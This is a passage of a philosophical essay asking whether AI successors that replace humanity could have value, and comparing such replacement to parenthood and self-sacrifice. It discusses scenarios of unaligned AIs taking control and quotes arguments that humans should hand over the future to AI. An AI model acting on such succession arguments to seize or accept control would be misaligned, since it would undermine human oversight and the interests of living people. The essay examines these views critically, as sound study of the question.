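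If the enclave contains the last humans apart from the engineer, the final value Frick attributes to humanity gives her an additional reason to save the enclave. It would give a machine engineer in her place the same reason, whereas loyalty might lead the machine engineer to favour the city. Frick doesn't say how strong this reason is, so it is unclear whether it could outweigh 990,000 extra deaths.

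Suppose the station belongs to the machines and still works, but the enclave's generator has failed. To save the humans, the engineer would have to cut off the city's power and kill a million machines. Loyalty doesn't justify that. A person may save a brother before two strangers, but not by taking the strangers' life jackets. By the same rule, if the humans' generator were the one that worked, it would be wrong for the machines to take it, even to save a million of their own.

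## Would a non-human civilisation contain anything of value?

In the story, the machines in the city were conscious and lived good lives by assumption. Nobody knows whether real successors would be like that. For people who value humanity for what it leads to, how bad replacement would be depends largely on whether they would.

To judge a non-human civilisation, we would need to know whether its members were conscious, whether their lives went well, and whether they aimed at anything worth having. A city of machines could be as busy as Tokyo without anyone in it feeling anything. Its workers could be conscious but live in constant dread. Or they could be content but want only to turn every planet they reach into titanium cubes.

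Whether an AI has experiences is a separate question from whether it has good aims, though the two are easy to confuse. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the effort to build AI that tries to do what humans want), warned in 2018 that people who rightly care about the welfare of AIs may end up happy with whatever AIs choose to do. A prisoner's ability to suffer entitles him to decent treatment, but not to run the country. Conversely, an AI that felt nothing could fill galaxies with happy creatures if that was its goal. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter far more for the distant future than its experiences do. He also expects that developers will be able to make AIs that seem sympathetic, so the AIs people feel most sorry for may not be the ones that deserve sympathy.

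### Would the successors be conscious?

A being is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if it has subjective experiences, such as the taste of coffee. A coffee machine presumably isn't conscious in this sense.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will soon be conscious or robustly agentic (roughly, pursuing goals of their own). That possibility justifies precautions, but it is too uncertain to justify risking the whole future on the assumption that machines will have experiences. Opinion was still unsettled when the philosopher Robert Long discussed the subject in Rodriguez (2026), *Robert Long on how we're not ready for AI consciousness*. Language models might have human-like mental states because they imitate human writing, or they might have unfamiliar experiences centred on completing patterns, in which case people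 would find it hard to tell whether those experiences were pleasant.

Matthew Barnett is more confident that advanced AIs would be conscious. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both lines, it is probably not a rare accident. Barnett adds that most theories of consciousness explain it by how a mind processes information, not by anything peculiar to living tissue. On global workspace theory, for instance, a mind is conscious of whatever information it makes available to many of its parts at once, which a machine could also do.

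In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, on their book's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess instead that most AIs smarter than humans would not be conscious. They argue that consciousness may help humans think without being the only way to do that work, just as fireflies glow through a chemical reaction in their own cells while deep-sea anglerfish keep glowing bacteria. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, beat the best human players without enjoying the game. They add that an AI that started out conscious might replace that part of itself with something more efficient. But they admit that training an AI to predict humans could lead it to copy some of the mechanisms behind human feelings.

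The octopus and Deep Blue are both weak evidence about whether AIs would be conscious. Deep Blue did one narrow task, and an AI that managed a civilisation might need abilities that bring consciousness with them. Octopus and human brains differ greatly, but both evolved under similar constraints. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the subject with Barnett, notes that an animal has to act and learn with the same brain, whereas AI developers can separate the two. Usually, an algorithm outside the AI adjusts it during training, and the reward is never an input to the AI's own thinking. Shah put the chance at about 20% that pleasure and pain solve a problem that animals have and AIs don't, though he called the number "very made-up".

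Questioning machines may not reveal whether they are conscious. Lavazza and his co-author Murilo Vilaça discuss a test that asks a machine about ideas such as reincarnation, leaving one's body, or swapping bodies with someone else. They think advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it. Human writing is full of these ideas, so a model trained on it could produce convincing answers whether or not it was conscious.

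### What an unconscious civilisation would be worth

Lavazza and Vilaça propose that robots inherit the Earth after a virus or climate change wipes out humanity, and their proposal doesn't depend on the robots being conscious. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which the mother of a very ill girl wants a robot to learn her daughter's habits and attitudes so that it can replace the girl if she dies. Lavazza and Vilaça imagine a whole society of such copies, without the more antisocial human tendencies.

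Lavazza and Vilaça accept that much of the world's value would disappear with human experience, but think some would remain. Unconscious robots could still behave morally, as when Klara gives up a part she needs in the hope of helping the girl. The robots could also try to restart life from chemicals or speed up evolution until conscious beings existed again. Lavazza and Vilaça conclude that the robots might have a kind of value between instrumental and intrinsic.

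In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler uses two cases to support his doubts about the value of unconscious successors. He first asks how many people would want extra years of life spent like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if they wrote an ambitious novel in that time that nobody would ever consciously read. He then imagines a world where programs like AlphaZero, which taught itself to play board games at a superhuman level, take science and culture to new heights, but no conscious being exists to notice.

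The sleepwalker case shows that an unconscious life would be worth little to the person living it, but not that the novel would be worthless, since someone can admire a book without wanting the author's life. The AlphaZero case tests more directly whether work produced without consciousness has value. A perfectionist, who values excellence for its own sake, could disagree with Erler about that case, because a proof is just as valid if nobody reads it. But perfectionists usually value understanding more than correct strings of symbols, and it is unclear whether anything in that world would understand the proofs.

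The robots' ability to restart life is a better reason for building them, but it makes them valuable in the same way as a seed bank. If they had a one in a hundred chance of bringing back a civilisation as good as ours, that ability would be worth about a hundredth as much as that civilisation.

Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of robot successors might hold off a hostile superintelligence. Erler replies that a network able to do that could presumably have saved the humans. The plan therefore makes most sense as insurance against disasters that machines could survive but not prevent. Erler thinks the reasons for it would be much stronger if the successors were conscious.

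Some versions of the total view don't require consciousness for value. If satisfying preferences is what makes a life good, an unconscious machine that wanted a trillion titanium cubes would make the world better by getting them. Barnett notes that on such a view it shouldn't much matter whether AIs are conscious. Others will take this implication about the cubes as evidence against the view.

### Would their lives go well?

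Barnett argues that odd goals don't have to make a life bad. A person can get satisfaction from a luxury watch, and a conscious paperclip maker might get as much from another paperclip. The paperclip has no value in itself, but on the total view the satisfaction counts regardless of its cause.

A commenter on Barnett's essay replied that AIs would probably spend much more of their time producing things than enjoying them. Pain might be too crude a motive for a clever worker, but fear and stress could still be useful. In *Losing the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they think the most efficient minds wouldn't use pleasure and pain at all. If they are right, competition for efficiency would remove joy along with suffering. If not, it might keep whichever feelings made AIs work hardest, even unpleasant ones.

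A bad civilisation could be worse than an empty galaxy. Besides making its own members suffer, it could spread across space and take over worlds where other valuable life would have arisen. A nuclear war that killed everyone on Earth would not affect those worlds.

### Value on purpose and value by accident

Barnett's main claim is that aligning AI with human preferences may be roughly neutral on the total view, which counts good lives equally whoever lives them. AIs would presumably try to satisfy their own preferences whether or not those matched ours. The obvious reply is that humans would deliberately create more happy beings if they stayed in charge than unaligned AIs would.

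Barnett doubts this because few humans are utilitarians. People are having fewer children, and they mostly bring other conscious creatures into existence to use them, as farmers do. Many would rather preserve a forest than replace it with a data centre full of happy minds. Barnett expects that humans with obedient AI would spend most of their wealth on their own comfort. Whether their AI workers were conscious would then depend mainly on what was cheapest, and an unaligned civilisation would face similar costs.

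He also thinks unaligned AIs would be less alien than the paperclip example suggests, because developers train them on human writing, which is full of ideas about what has value. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* he writes that, from an impartial point of view, favouring human values over AI values is "largely arbitrary".

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disagreed with Barnett. He expects almost all value to come from beings trying to create it, and very little to arise as a by-product of economic activity. Suppose a civilisation uses 1% of its computers to run the best lives it can design and 99% for ordinary business. If the first group produces a thousand times as much happiness per computer, it accounts for about 91% of the total, so what ordinary people or AIs do with their money makes little difference.

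On this account, a civilisation's value depends mainly on how many beings would try to do good on a large scale, and how well they would choose. Greenblatt expects humans who think carefully for a very long time, with advice from much smarter minds, to agree with him about a lot. He expects less agreement from AIs that had seized power, because training may have given them messy and peculiar goals. Even an AI that wanted to create good experiences might disagree with him so much about which experiences are good that its efforts would produce a hundredth as much value by his standards.

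The altruists needn't be a majority. If 90% of people wanted status symbols such as land on Earth or the prettiest stars, the altruistic 10% might cheaply buy most of the galaxy's computing power and fill it with good lives.

Barnett answered that happiness counts for no less when its cause is selfish. An AI that makes itself blissful adds as much to the world as one that makes somebody else blissful. Greenblatt replied that selfish beings have little reason to create others. Ten billion people, however happy, would be only a tiny fraction of the population the galaxy could support. But this point can also count against human control. Barnett suggests that if alignment leads to a small population of very rich humans, a much larger population of poorer AIs might be better on the total view.

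Shah used a hypothetical calculation to argue for human control. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values that use human moral concepts, and humans hold a thousand of them, including utilitarianism. If humans direct the future and each set they hold gets equal weight, utilitarianism gets a thousandth of the influence. If an unaligned AI directs it with values selected at random from the million, utilitarianism gets a millionth on average.

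Barnett asked whether this was also a reason to fear the next generation of humans, whose values may drift. Shah said it was, to some extent, but that he shares much more background with future humans than with an unaligned AI. That seems right, but the factor of a thousand comes entirely from assuming that the AI's values are random, and Barnett's point about human writing gives some reason to think they wouldn't be.

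The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In an earlier discussion, *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), Greenblatt guessed that unaligned AIs which took over might achieve 10–30% of the value of a good future. Barnett gave rough figures of 15% for unaligned AI built immediately, 100% for aligned AI built immediately, and 50% for aligned AI built in a hundred years. He rated the delayed future lower because the people and communities he cares about would mostly be gone, so he wasn't applying the total view there.

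On those figures, building AI now would be better than waiting a century for guaranteed alignment, as long as the AI had more than about a 41% chance of being aligned. At 41%, the expected value of building now is 0.41 × 100 + 0.59 × 15, or about 50, the same as waiting. So Barnett can agree with Greenblatt that an unaligned civilisation would be much worse and still oppose a long delay.

### Why caring about other minds may not come by default

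Yudkowsky and Soares share Barnett's hope for a future full of strange and happy minds, but they don't expect unaligned AI to produce one. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares compares his liking for vanilla ice cream with his desire for everyone else to have whatever ice cream they enjoy. The second desire is more generous, but it is still one he happens to have. People may wish an ant queen well, but that doesn't make her wish them well.

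An AI trained on human writing might not share human values. It could understand generosity without being generous, just as a con artist can understand trust without being trustworthy. Knowing what humans value would help the AI predict them, whatever its own goals were.

*Losing the Future* adds that good things are likely to last into the far future only if somebody wants them there. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the chance a superintelligence would care about consciousness is "significantly less than" 50%, and that the chance it would care about happy experiences is lower still. They also fear an AI that cares only about happiness, because it might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure. They would see this as a tragedy, even though it would be a triumph on the simplest version of the total view, so they disagree with Barnett about what is valuable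 as well as about what AIs will do.

Complexity would not be enough either. In a parable on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, an AI covers galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows in which no two speeches are alike, but nobody is watching and the puppets feel nothing. An AI that met Faggella's standards could do this. The stated lesson is that people who want a varied future shouldn't give all the power to a mind that doesn't want one.

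Christiano accepts that AI takeover would probably be a mistake, but in the discussion of Soares's essay he disputes how indifferent AIs would be. Humans care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can't help them. Yudkowsky attributes this to a series of accidents in human evolution. Christiano replies that humans are the only example we have, and that a list of possible causes doesn't show that kindness is rare. Another commenter suggests that AIs might come to care about one another if developers trained them in groups and rewarded cooperation.

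One species is weak evidence for either side. Slight kindness from an AI would do more for surviving humans than for the value of the wider universe. If an AI cared about them just enough to spend a trillionth of its resources on what they want, they might live comfortably, but the rest could still go to the puppet shows.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented to show how the three questions combine. Suppose a good future directed by humans has a value of 100 and an empty universe has a value of 0. Suppose also that an AI civilisation has a 50% chance of being conscious. If it is conscious, its members' lives have a 60% chance of going well. If they do, the civilisation has a 20% chance of also aiming at something worth having.

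| AI civilisation | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not conscious | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Conscious, but lives go badly | 0.20 | −10 | −2.0 |
| Lives go well, but only as a by-product | 0.24 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Lives go well, and it aims at something worth having | 0.06 | 90 | 5.4 |

The expected value is 4.6, slightly better than an empty universe and far worse than the human future. More than half of the positive value comes from an outcome with a 6% chance. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

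| Change | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Chance of consciousness rises from 50% to 70% | 6.4 |
| Chance of good lives rises from 60% to 80% | 7.8 |
| Chance of good aims rises from 20% to 40% | 9.7 |
| By-product happiness is worth 90, not 5 | 25.0 |
| Bad lives are worth −90, not −10 | −11.4 |

Of the three probabilities, the chance of good aims makes the most difference to the civilisation's value when each rises by twenty percentage points. The value given to happiness that nobody is aiming for matters even more, and this is what Barnett and Greenblatt disagree about. If this by-product happiness is worth as much as the deliberate kind, the civilisation's value depends on whether AIs are conscious and live well, not on their aims. The possibility of terrible lives matters almost as much as the value of by-product happiness, and it can make the whole civilisation worse than nothing.

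The example leaves out unconscious AIs that create happy beings on purpose. If an unconscious civilisation had a 2% chance of doing this, with a value of 90, the example's overall expected value would rise by 0.9.

### Which AIs would make good successors?

Individual AIs can differ greatly from the average, so Christiano asks which unaligned AIs people should be willing to hand the universe to. He calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction.

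On the scale used above, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth more than that if we judge by outcomes alone. Christiano's estimate for unaligned AI in general is well below that. He guessed that its flourishing would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, though he thought further reflection might move the figure to zero or above 90%. An average of 25% could mean that every AI civilisation would be mediocre, or that a quarter of them would be excellent and the rest worthless. In the second case, it would be extremely useful to be able to tell them apart.

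He thinks at least some would qualify, partly because of the golden rule. He wants to help people in poverty and animals on factory farms, who can't repay him, because he would want the same in their place. He would likewise be uneasy if the people of Earth ruined the people of Alpha Centauri for their own benefit. Humans have power over unaligned AI only because they got here first. A considerate civilisation might therefore let a decent but alien mind take over instead of risking extinction to keep control.

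Christiano describes a plan that he calls insane. Humans simulate the evolution of life on a computer until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than their own. Then they show its members the real world and hand control of it to them. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and get another's, and none would have to gamble on aligning AI.

Selfish civilisations would undermine the arrangement by accepting a new world without giving up their old one. The simulators would therefore release only people who would do the same for others. If one simulated civilisation in ten passed this test, finding a suitable one would take about ten times the resources of running one simulation. Even selfish people might have a reason to join in, since they can't be sure that they aren't in a simulation themselves, being tested on whether they are generous enough to be released.

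Commenters objected that predicting how an alien society would behave might be as hard as aligning an AI, and that its members might only pretend to be generous. They added that simulating evolution could involve enormous animal suffering. Another reader observed that people would accept the simulated civilisation because they expected it to share many of their values. The case therefore shows that a good successor needn't be trying to do what humans want, but not that its values could be very different from human values.

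The golden rule also applies more easily to aliens, who already have lives and homes to lose, than to AIs that nobody has built. Christiano's symmetry argument holds best for minds with a history like ours, and he acknowledges that real AIs would differ from evolved civilisations in ways that make the comparison confusing.

### Keeping the choice open

Christiano still thinks humans should build aligned AI first, even if they knew how to make an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor. This would preserve *option value*, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. People with aligned AI could study consciousness and ethics for as long as they liked, then create successors if that seemed best. Option value also underlies Kulveit's warning that a mistaken handover might be permanent.

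Suppose a particular kind of AI successor is equally likely to be worth 120 or 0, while a future under human direction is worth 100. Handing over now has an expected value of 60. If humans wait until they know which it is, they can hand over in the good case and keep control in the bad one, for an expected value of 110. Waiting is better in this example unless the delay loses more than 50. On the total view, Bostrom's reasoning about how long galaxies last suggests that the delay would lose very little, provided that humanity survives the wait.

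Barnett objects that the option's value depends on the people who hold it. If humans would refuse to hand over the galaxy no matter what they learned, waiting would be worth 100, which is still better than 60, but the ability to choose would add nothing. If they would also waste the galaxy on their own comfort, the human future might be worth much less than 100. He adds that AIs or later humans with different values will replace today's humans in any case, and that a long delay would be bad for people now alive.

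The objection about waste weakens the argument most for people who think ordinary human preferences produce little of value. If the human future were worth only 20, waiting to learn about the successor would have an average value of 70, compared with 60 for handing over now. A delay that reduced that value by more than 10 would therefore make handing over now the better choice. Christiano regards finding out which AIs would be good successors as a backup plan in case alignment proves too difficult. He wrote that very little work had gone into it, and that it might be much easier or much harder than alignment.

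## The comparisons with having children and with self-sacrifice

Many people see no need to find out which AIs would make good successors. Christiano finds that many of them instinctively wish AI descendants well, whatever those descendants do, and he traces this to a comparison with children. Parents leave the world to their children without testing whether they deserve it. People also admire those who give up their lives for others. If giving way to AI resembled either of these, it would be much less strange than it sounds.

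### Mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the comparison with children famous in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He described the machines of the time as newborns that needed "parental care", and expected machines to match human complexity within a century and then far exceed it. He predicted that the human race would be swept away by cultural change, "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

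In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec explains that he calls the machines children because humans have two kinds of heredity. DNA carries one, while language, books and example carry the other. He thinks the cultural kind already contains far more information, but until now it has needed human bodies. Intelligent robots could carry it without them. Libraries would preserve the biological heritage, which he thinks would matter much less.

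Moravec is right that a child needn't share its parents' DNA, since an adopted daughter is her parents' child. But carrying human culture isn't enough to make something our child. A large library holds more of that culture than any child does, and nobody thinks of a library as offspring. An adopted daughter also has a life of her own and people who brought her up, so whether robots could be our children depends on whether they would have anything similar.

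The idea still has admirers among people who build AI. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to reproduce biologically, because they could upload their minds instead. This hope differs from Moravec's hope for robot children, because a person who lives on as an upload hasn't had a child.

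### Strange descendants

Robin Hanson takes the comparison literally. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) he argues that future human-level AIs will be our descendants, not rival aliens:

1. Your "genes", in a broad sense, are whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants.
2. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA.
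3. People are giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and respect for law, and AIs will tend to pass these on to the AIs they build.
4. AIs will therefore carry our genes, which makes them our descendants.
5. Natural selection favours instincts that favour descendants, however strange, so fighting AIs because they are strange is an evolutionary mistake.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics (the study of how ideas spread), rejects the claim that AIs are our descendants as a basic confusion. Genes and ideas do spread differently. A teacher with no children may pass on her love of geometry to a thousand pupils, but none of them inherits her DNA. An inborn instinct to raise machines instead of babies would die out with the people who had it. Moravec is franker about this than Hanson, since he expects DNA to lose an evolutionary race and be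 "out of a job".

Hanson also imagines someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because people in space would eventually outnumber those at home and might kill them. He thinks this is a mistake, since no space people exist yet and they would be our descendants too. But he concedes that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be worse suited to space than other people's. That concession matters more for AI than for space, because anyone who hopes for biological grandchildren can expect them to be worse suited than AIs to a world that AIs run. By Hanson's reasoning, they may therefore have grounds to resist.

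Hanson also argues that our biological descendants will come to hold values that seem strange to us, so strange values are no special objection to AI. This argument doesn't depend on calling AIs descendants. In an exchange that Frank Lantz recounts in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson says that people in ancient times cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how widely human values vary. Another speaker suggests that AIs could have any values, whereas biology limits human values. Hanson suspects that most fear of AI is fear of future change in general. The research organisation Forethought likewise calls strange AI values "not a unique downside", because values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway.

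Two futures can both lose some of what we value without being equally bad. Suppose a future that fully realised our present values would be worth 100 by those values. If ten thousand years of human change would reduce this to 40, and AI values would reduce it to 5, the human future would contain eight times as much of what we care about. Hanson's argument works only if future human values would differ from ours about as much as AI values would, and even then people could consistently worry about both.

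In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Hanson (2025) attributes to them the premise that knowing how evolution or training produced a mind tells us little about what it will want in new surroundings. Evolution produced human minds, so the premise should apply to our descendants too. But we have some evidence about how humans respond to new surroundings. People in modern cities still love their children and grieve for their friends, even though evolution shaped them for life in small bands of hunter-gatherers. Nobody has comparable evidence about AIs that run a civilisation.

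Hanson's ranking of futures gives very little weight to the survival of biological humans. In answers on Econlib (2016), he scored futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). A future in which humans never build AI and eventually die out gets 2. One in which they create "ems", computer emulations of human brains, gets 5, or 4.9 if biological humans die out a year later. Never creating ems therefore lowers the score by 3 points, thirty times as much as losing biological humans does. Since ems start as copies of particular people, someone who believes that uploading preserves a person could accept these scores and still object to AIs built from scratch.

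### What artificial offspring could do for us

Danaher argues that creating artificial offspring could make people's present lives more meaningful. He starts from Scheffler's conjecture that the value of much of what people do depends on others living after them. He then argues that artificial offspring could provide this collective afterlife, and might do so better than biological offspring.

Danaher uses Scheffler's story of worldwide infertility to argue that biological ties aren't essential. People in the story despair, although most of the children who will never be born would have been strangers to them. Danaher infers that people need successors who share their way of life, including their values, projects and traditions, but that these successors needn't share their genes. The story doesn't quite show this, because all the missing children would have been human. It shows that people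 can care about the future without having their own children in it, but leaves open whether they could care as much about a future without humans.

Danaher gives several reasons why artificial offspring might do better. They could pursue science, art and moral progress without getting tired. They wouldn't need oxygen or clean water, so they could continue human projects around other stars after the Sun destroys the Earth. Building them would also spare women the burdens of pregnancy and avoid the risk that a child will have a painful genetic disorder or neglectful parents.

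He is less worried than many people about whether the machines would feel anything. He argues that we can only infer other people's experiences, so we should judge machines by their behaviour too. But behaviour isn't our only evidence about other people. They also have brains like ours and share ancestors with us, which gives us reasons to think they are conscious that we wouldn't have for a machine that behaved the same way.

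Danaher says that his argument is about how artificial offspring would affect us, not how existing would affect them. He offers it as only one reason among others, and moral objections might outweigh it. It is an incomplete reason for becoming a parent, though. Many people find that children give their lives meaning, but if a daughter's life were miserable, her father couldn't defend having her by saying how much meaning she had given his own life.

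Danaher's opening example comes from *Star Trek*, where the android Data builds a daughter called Lal, grows close to her, and loses her to a design fault. Lal is easy to accept as a child because Data makes her, raises her and tries to save her life. Danaher's definition of artificial offspring requires none of this. They need only be human-like without being human, and they could begin life as adults with no parents.

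### Checking the comparison with parenthood

Bringing a child into the world is acceptable for several reasons. Parents usually choose to have the child, shape its character up to a point, and live alongside it for decades, and the child doesn't displace them or anyone else.

People don't ask their neighbours' permission to have a baby, because one more baby takes little from them. If the baby were going to inherit every house in the street, the neighbours would deserve a say. A small number of companies decide what kinds of advanced AI to build, so if one of those AIs replaced humanity, billions of people would have become its "parents" without choosing to.

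Developers can shape an AI much more thoroughly than parents can shape a child, which raises a moral problem if the AI is a moral patient. Hanson complains in Quillette that people who insist on total alignment want AIs to be "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both threatening humanity and mistreating the AIs. Parents who brought up a son to want nothing except to serve them would wrong him, even if he was happy. But parents can give a child a good deal of freedom partly because the child is born with a human brain and is ready to love the people who look after it. Developers can't count on an AI to have a similar disposition, so giving it the same freedom is much riskier.

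It is also unclear how much humans and their successors would share their lives. Moravec expects machines to move their industry into space and leave humans on Earth in "a nature preserve subsidized from space". He admits that life there might seem pointless to people who could only listen while their brilliant descendants described new discoveries in baby talk. He also imagines an uploaded mind that runs 10,000 times as fast as a brain, so that a one-minute conversation would seem to last about a week. A machine child that thought equally fast would do eighteen years of thinking in about sixteen hours.

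Some philosophers believe that children's vulnerability and dependence are central to what is good about raising them. Danaher replies that artificial offspring could still suffer accidents, attacks and power failures, and might need help when they first come into the world. Only this early need for help resembles childhood. Parents value being needed by someone who is growing up, and a robust adult who sometimes loses power wouldn't need them in that way.

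Finally, children outlive their parents but don't displace them. The parents would have died anyway, and their other children can have families too. AI successors would be more like a boy who grew up to own the whole town and left no room for anyone else to raise a family. His parents might still love him, but they couldn't expect the other families to be proud of him too.

### Children or companies

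Christiano thinks comparing AIs to the corporations we create is just as accurate as comparing them to our children. People who make the comparison with children imagine AIs spreading through the universe and making their own weird kind of art, but he finds it equally realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo doing the same with its own weird kind of profit-making. PepsiCo also grew out of human culture and may outlive everyone who now works there, but few people would be comforted to learn that it would inherit the galaxy.

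Many of the machines in Moravec's later work are companies. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) predicts that fully automated firms will support humanity in a "long, comfortable retirement". Humans will tax the firms, keep the vote to themselves, and write laws directly into the firms' software. He has few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because designers could make them enjoy it, an attitude few parents would take toward their children.

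Moravec expects this control to weaken away from Earth. Companies in space that lose their parent firms will redesign themselves as they like. They will seldom meet humans or tax collectors, so the laws in their software will rarely apply, and will matter less as the companies change. He hopes they will stay decent because a good reputation helps anyone who has to trade with others for a very long time. This gives them a reason to treat useful partners well, but it may do little for humans who have nothing to offer.

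The comparison with corporations has limits too. An ordinary company consists of people who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go to prison. Giving all the jobs to AIs would remove those restraints, and the company might behave worse than any existing one. A company also presumably feels nothing, whereas the AIs in it might be conscious. So corporations may be a better guide to how AIs will behave, while children may be a better guide to how people should treat AIs that can suffer.

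### Giving up one's life

Shiller sees something selfish in the fear that AI will end our species. He concludes that a utopia may be possible if humans have "the grace to step out of the way". That sounds more like giving up one's place for someone else than like having a child.

In March 1912 Captain Lawrence Oates was returning from the South Pole with three companions. He had severe frostbite and was slowing them down, so he walked out of their tent into a blizzard to give them a better chance of surviving. People have admired him ever since, but few think it would have been wrong for him to stay. Philosophers call acts like his *supererogatory*, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. One reason for this limit on duty is that someone else could nearly always benefit more from a person's savings or second kidney than she does. If she had to make every such sacrifice, she would hardly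 have a life of her own.

It also matters that Oates made the decision himself. If his companions had pushed him out of the tent, they would have gained the same advantage, but they would have killed him. The philosopher Robert Nozick makes a related point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person can reasonably put up with a painful operation for better health later, because the same person suffers and benefits. A society isn't a larger person who can do the same. When some of its members lose so that others can gain, the gain doesn't compensate the losers.

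### Can a species volunteer?

By the same reasoning, only individual humans could agree to give way to AI, because humanity is not a person and can't agree for them. A majority can set taxes for everyone, but Oates's companions would have had no right to send him into the snow by a vote of three to one. Governments couldn't consent for their citizens, and small children are too young to consent. People who agreed at twenty to have no children would also need to be free to change their minds at thirty-five.

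Shiller rules out force, so if 1% of people refused, those 80 million could keep humanity going. Even near-unanimous agreement probably wouldn't end the species by consent. If each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, about eight people would refuse on average, and the chance that nobody would refuse would be about one in 3,000.

The majority would owe those who refuse more than freedom from force. If they were spread evenly around the world, a town of 5,000 would have about fifty of them, probably too few to keep a school or a maternity ward open. Respecting their choice might require helping them gather in one place, with enough land and energy for their children. The majority could leave its own share of the world to machines, but not the minority's share.

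The rights of people who refuse to have children would also have limits. If most members of an orchestra want to disband, a violinist who wants to continue can't make them keep playing, but they can't stop her from performing with anyone willing to join her, or sell her violin. Similarly, people who want humanity to continue can't require others to have children, but those who refuse can't forbid them to have children with willing partners or dispose of what belongs to them.

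### Is childlessness a sacrifice?

Oates gave up his life, whereas people without children can live as long as anyone else. Whether they sacrifice anything depends on what they wanted. A couple who longed for a child but went without so that machines could have the resources would give up a great deal, while a couple who never wanted one might give up nothing, however much the machines gained. If a whole generation lost interest in having children, humanity could end without anyone making a deliberate sacrifice, though people might still find their work less worthwhile.

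Artificial offspring make it harder to describe replacement as a sacrifice. If they could give people everything they wanted from having descendants, as Danaher hopes, the last humans would lose little by having them instead, and replacement would not be heroic. If they couldn't, the last humans would lose a lot, and it would be harder to meet Shiller's condition that the losses from replacement be comparatively small.

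### Who would benefit?

Oates's companions already existed and had lives to lose. Most of the machines that would benefit from human extinction don't exist, and many never will unless humans give way. If humans refuse, no machine will be left disappointed, so refusing seems to wrong nobody.

People who think we have reasons to create good lives can accept that no one is wronged by never being created, and still think something would be lost. Shiller says that a choice benefits anyone who exists because of it and has a life worth living. Suppose engineers build a conscious machine called Ada, who lives happily for a thousand years. Ada can be glad that they built her, although she would have had no complaint if they hadn't. A choice can also be wrong without wronging anyone in particular, as Shiller's example of heating the planet suggests.

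This reply shows that possible beings may matter, but not that they matter as much as existing ones. Imagine a woman who knows that she can have a happy child only if she dies in childbirth. If she went ahead, her child would have reason to be grateful. If she decided against it, hardly anyone would think she had let somebody down. Now imagine a mother whose seven-year-old daughter has fallen into a river, and who doesn't dare go in after her. People might forgive the mother, but if the girl survived, they would understand why she felt let down. A believer in the total view could attribute the difference to sympathy, since the loss in both cases is a happy life. Most people will think the daughter's claim is stronger because she already exists.

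Once conscious machines exist, they are in the daughter's position. Cutting off their power would harm them, and they could reasonably ask for a share of the resources humans use, which they could get without humans dying out.

### The utility monster

A share might not be enough for machines that were much better than humans at turning resources into happiness. Nozick imagined such a creature as an objection to utilitarianism, and called it a *utility monster*. The monster always gains more happiness from what other people give up than they lose. A hungry man's only meal might give him 20 units of happiness but give the monster 100. If only total happiness matters, he should give the monster his meal, and everyone else should give it what they have too.

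Utilitarians don't usually recommend anything like this, because real people, unlike the monster, fill up and get less from each extra meal. A hungry person normally gains more from a meal than a well-fed person does, so sharing tends to increase happiness.

Most people think the man may keep his meal. It would be kind of him to share it, but the monster doesn't gain a right to the food by being able to enjoy it more. If so, machines that could be a thousand times happier than humans wouldn't have a right to humans' homes. The man could also choose to give the monster everything, as Oates gave up his life, but his neighbours couldn't make that choice for him.

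A utilitarian might reply that the case is too strange for our reactions to be reliable. Parfit doubted that we can really imagine a life worth millions of times as much as anyone else's. Machines might also have an advantage because there are more of them, rather than because each has a better life. Suppose the power that supports one human could support ten machines, each with a life as good as hers. None of them is a monster, and each has as strong a claim to the power as she does. Someone who would refuse the monster might still save the ten if there wasn't enough power for everyone. But that is a reason to save existing machines, not to build ten more and then ask her to make room for them.

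Refusing the monster also conflicts with one defence of how humans treat animals. Humans have turned forests into farmland and wild animals into livestock, and some people defend this by saying that humans are capable of much richer lives than animals. If that were a good enough reason, machines with far richer lives could justifiably treat humans the same way. Anyone who thinks the machines would be wrong needs a different defence, or should admit that some of the ways humans treat animals are wrong.

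In Nozick's story the utility monster already exists, but people can decide whether to build one. Believers in the total view would have a strong reason to build it, since it would produce so much happiness. Someone unsure of the total view would have a reason to hold back, because they might owe the monster a great deal once it existed.

### How far the comparisons go

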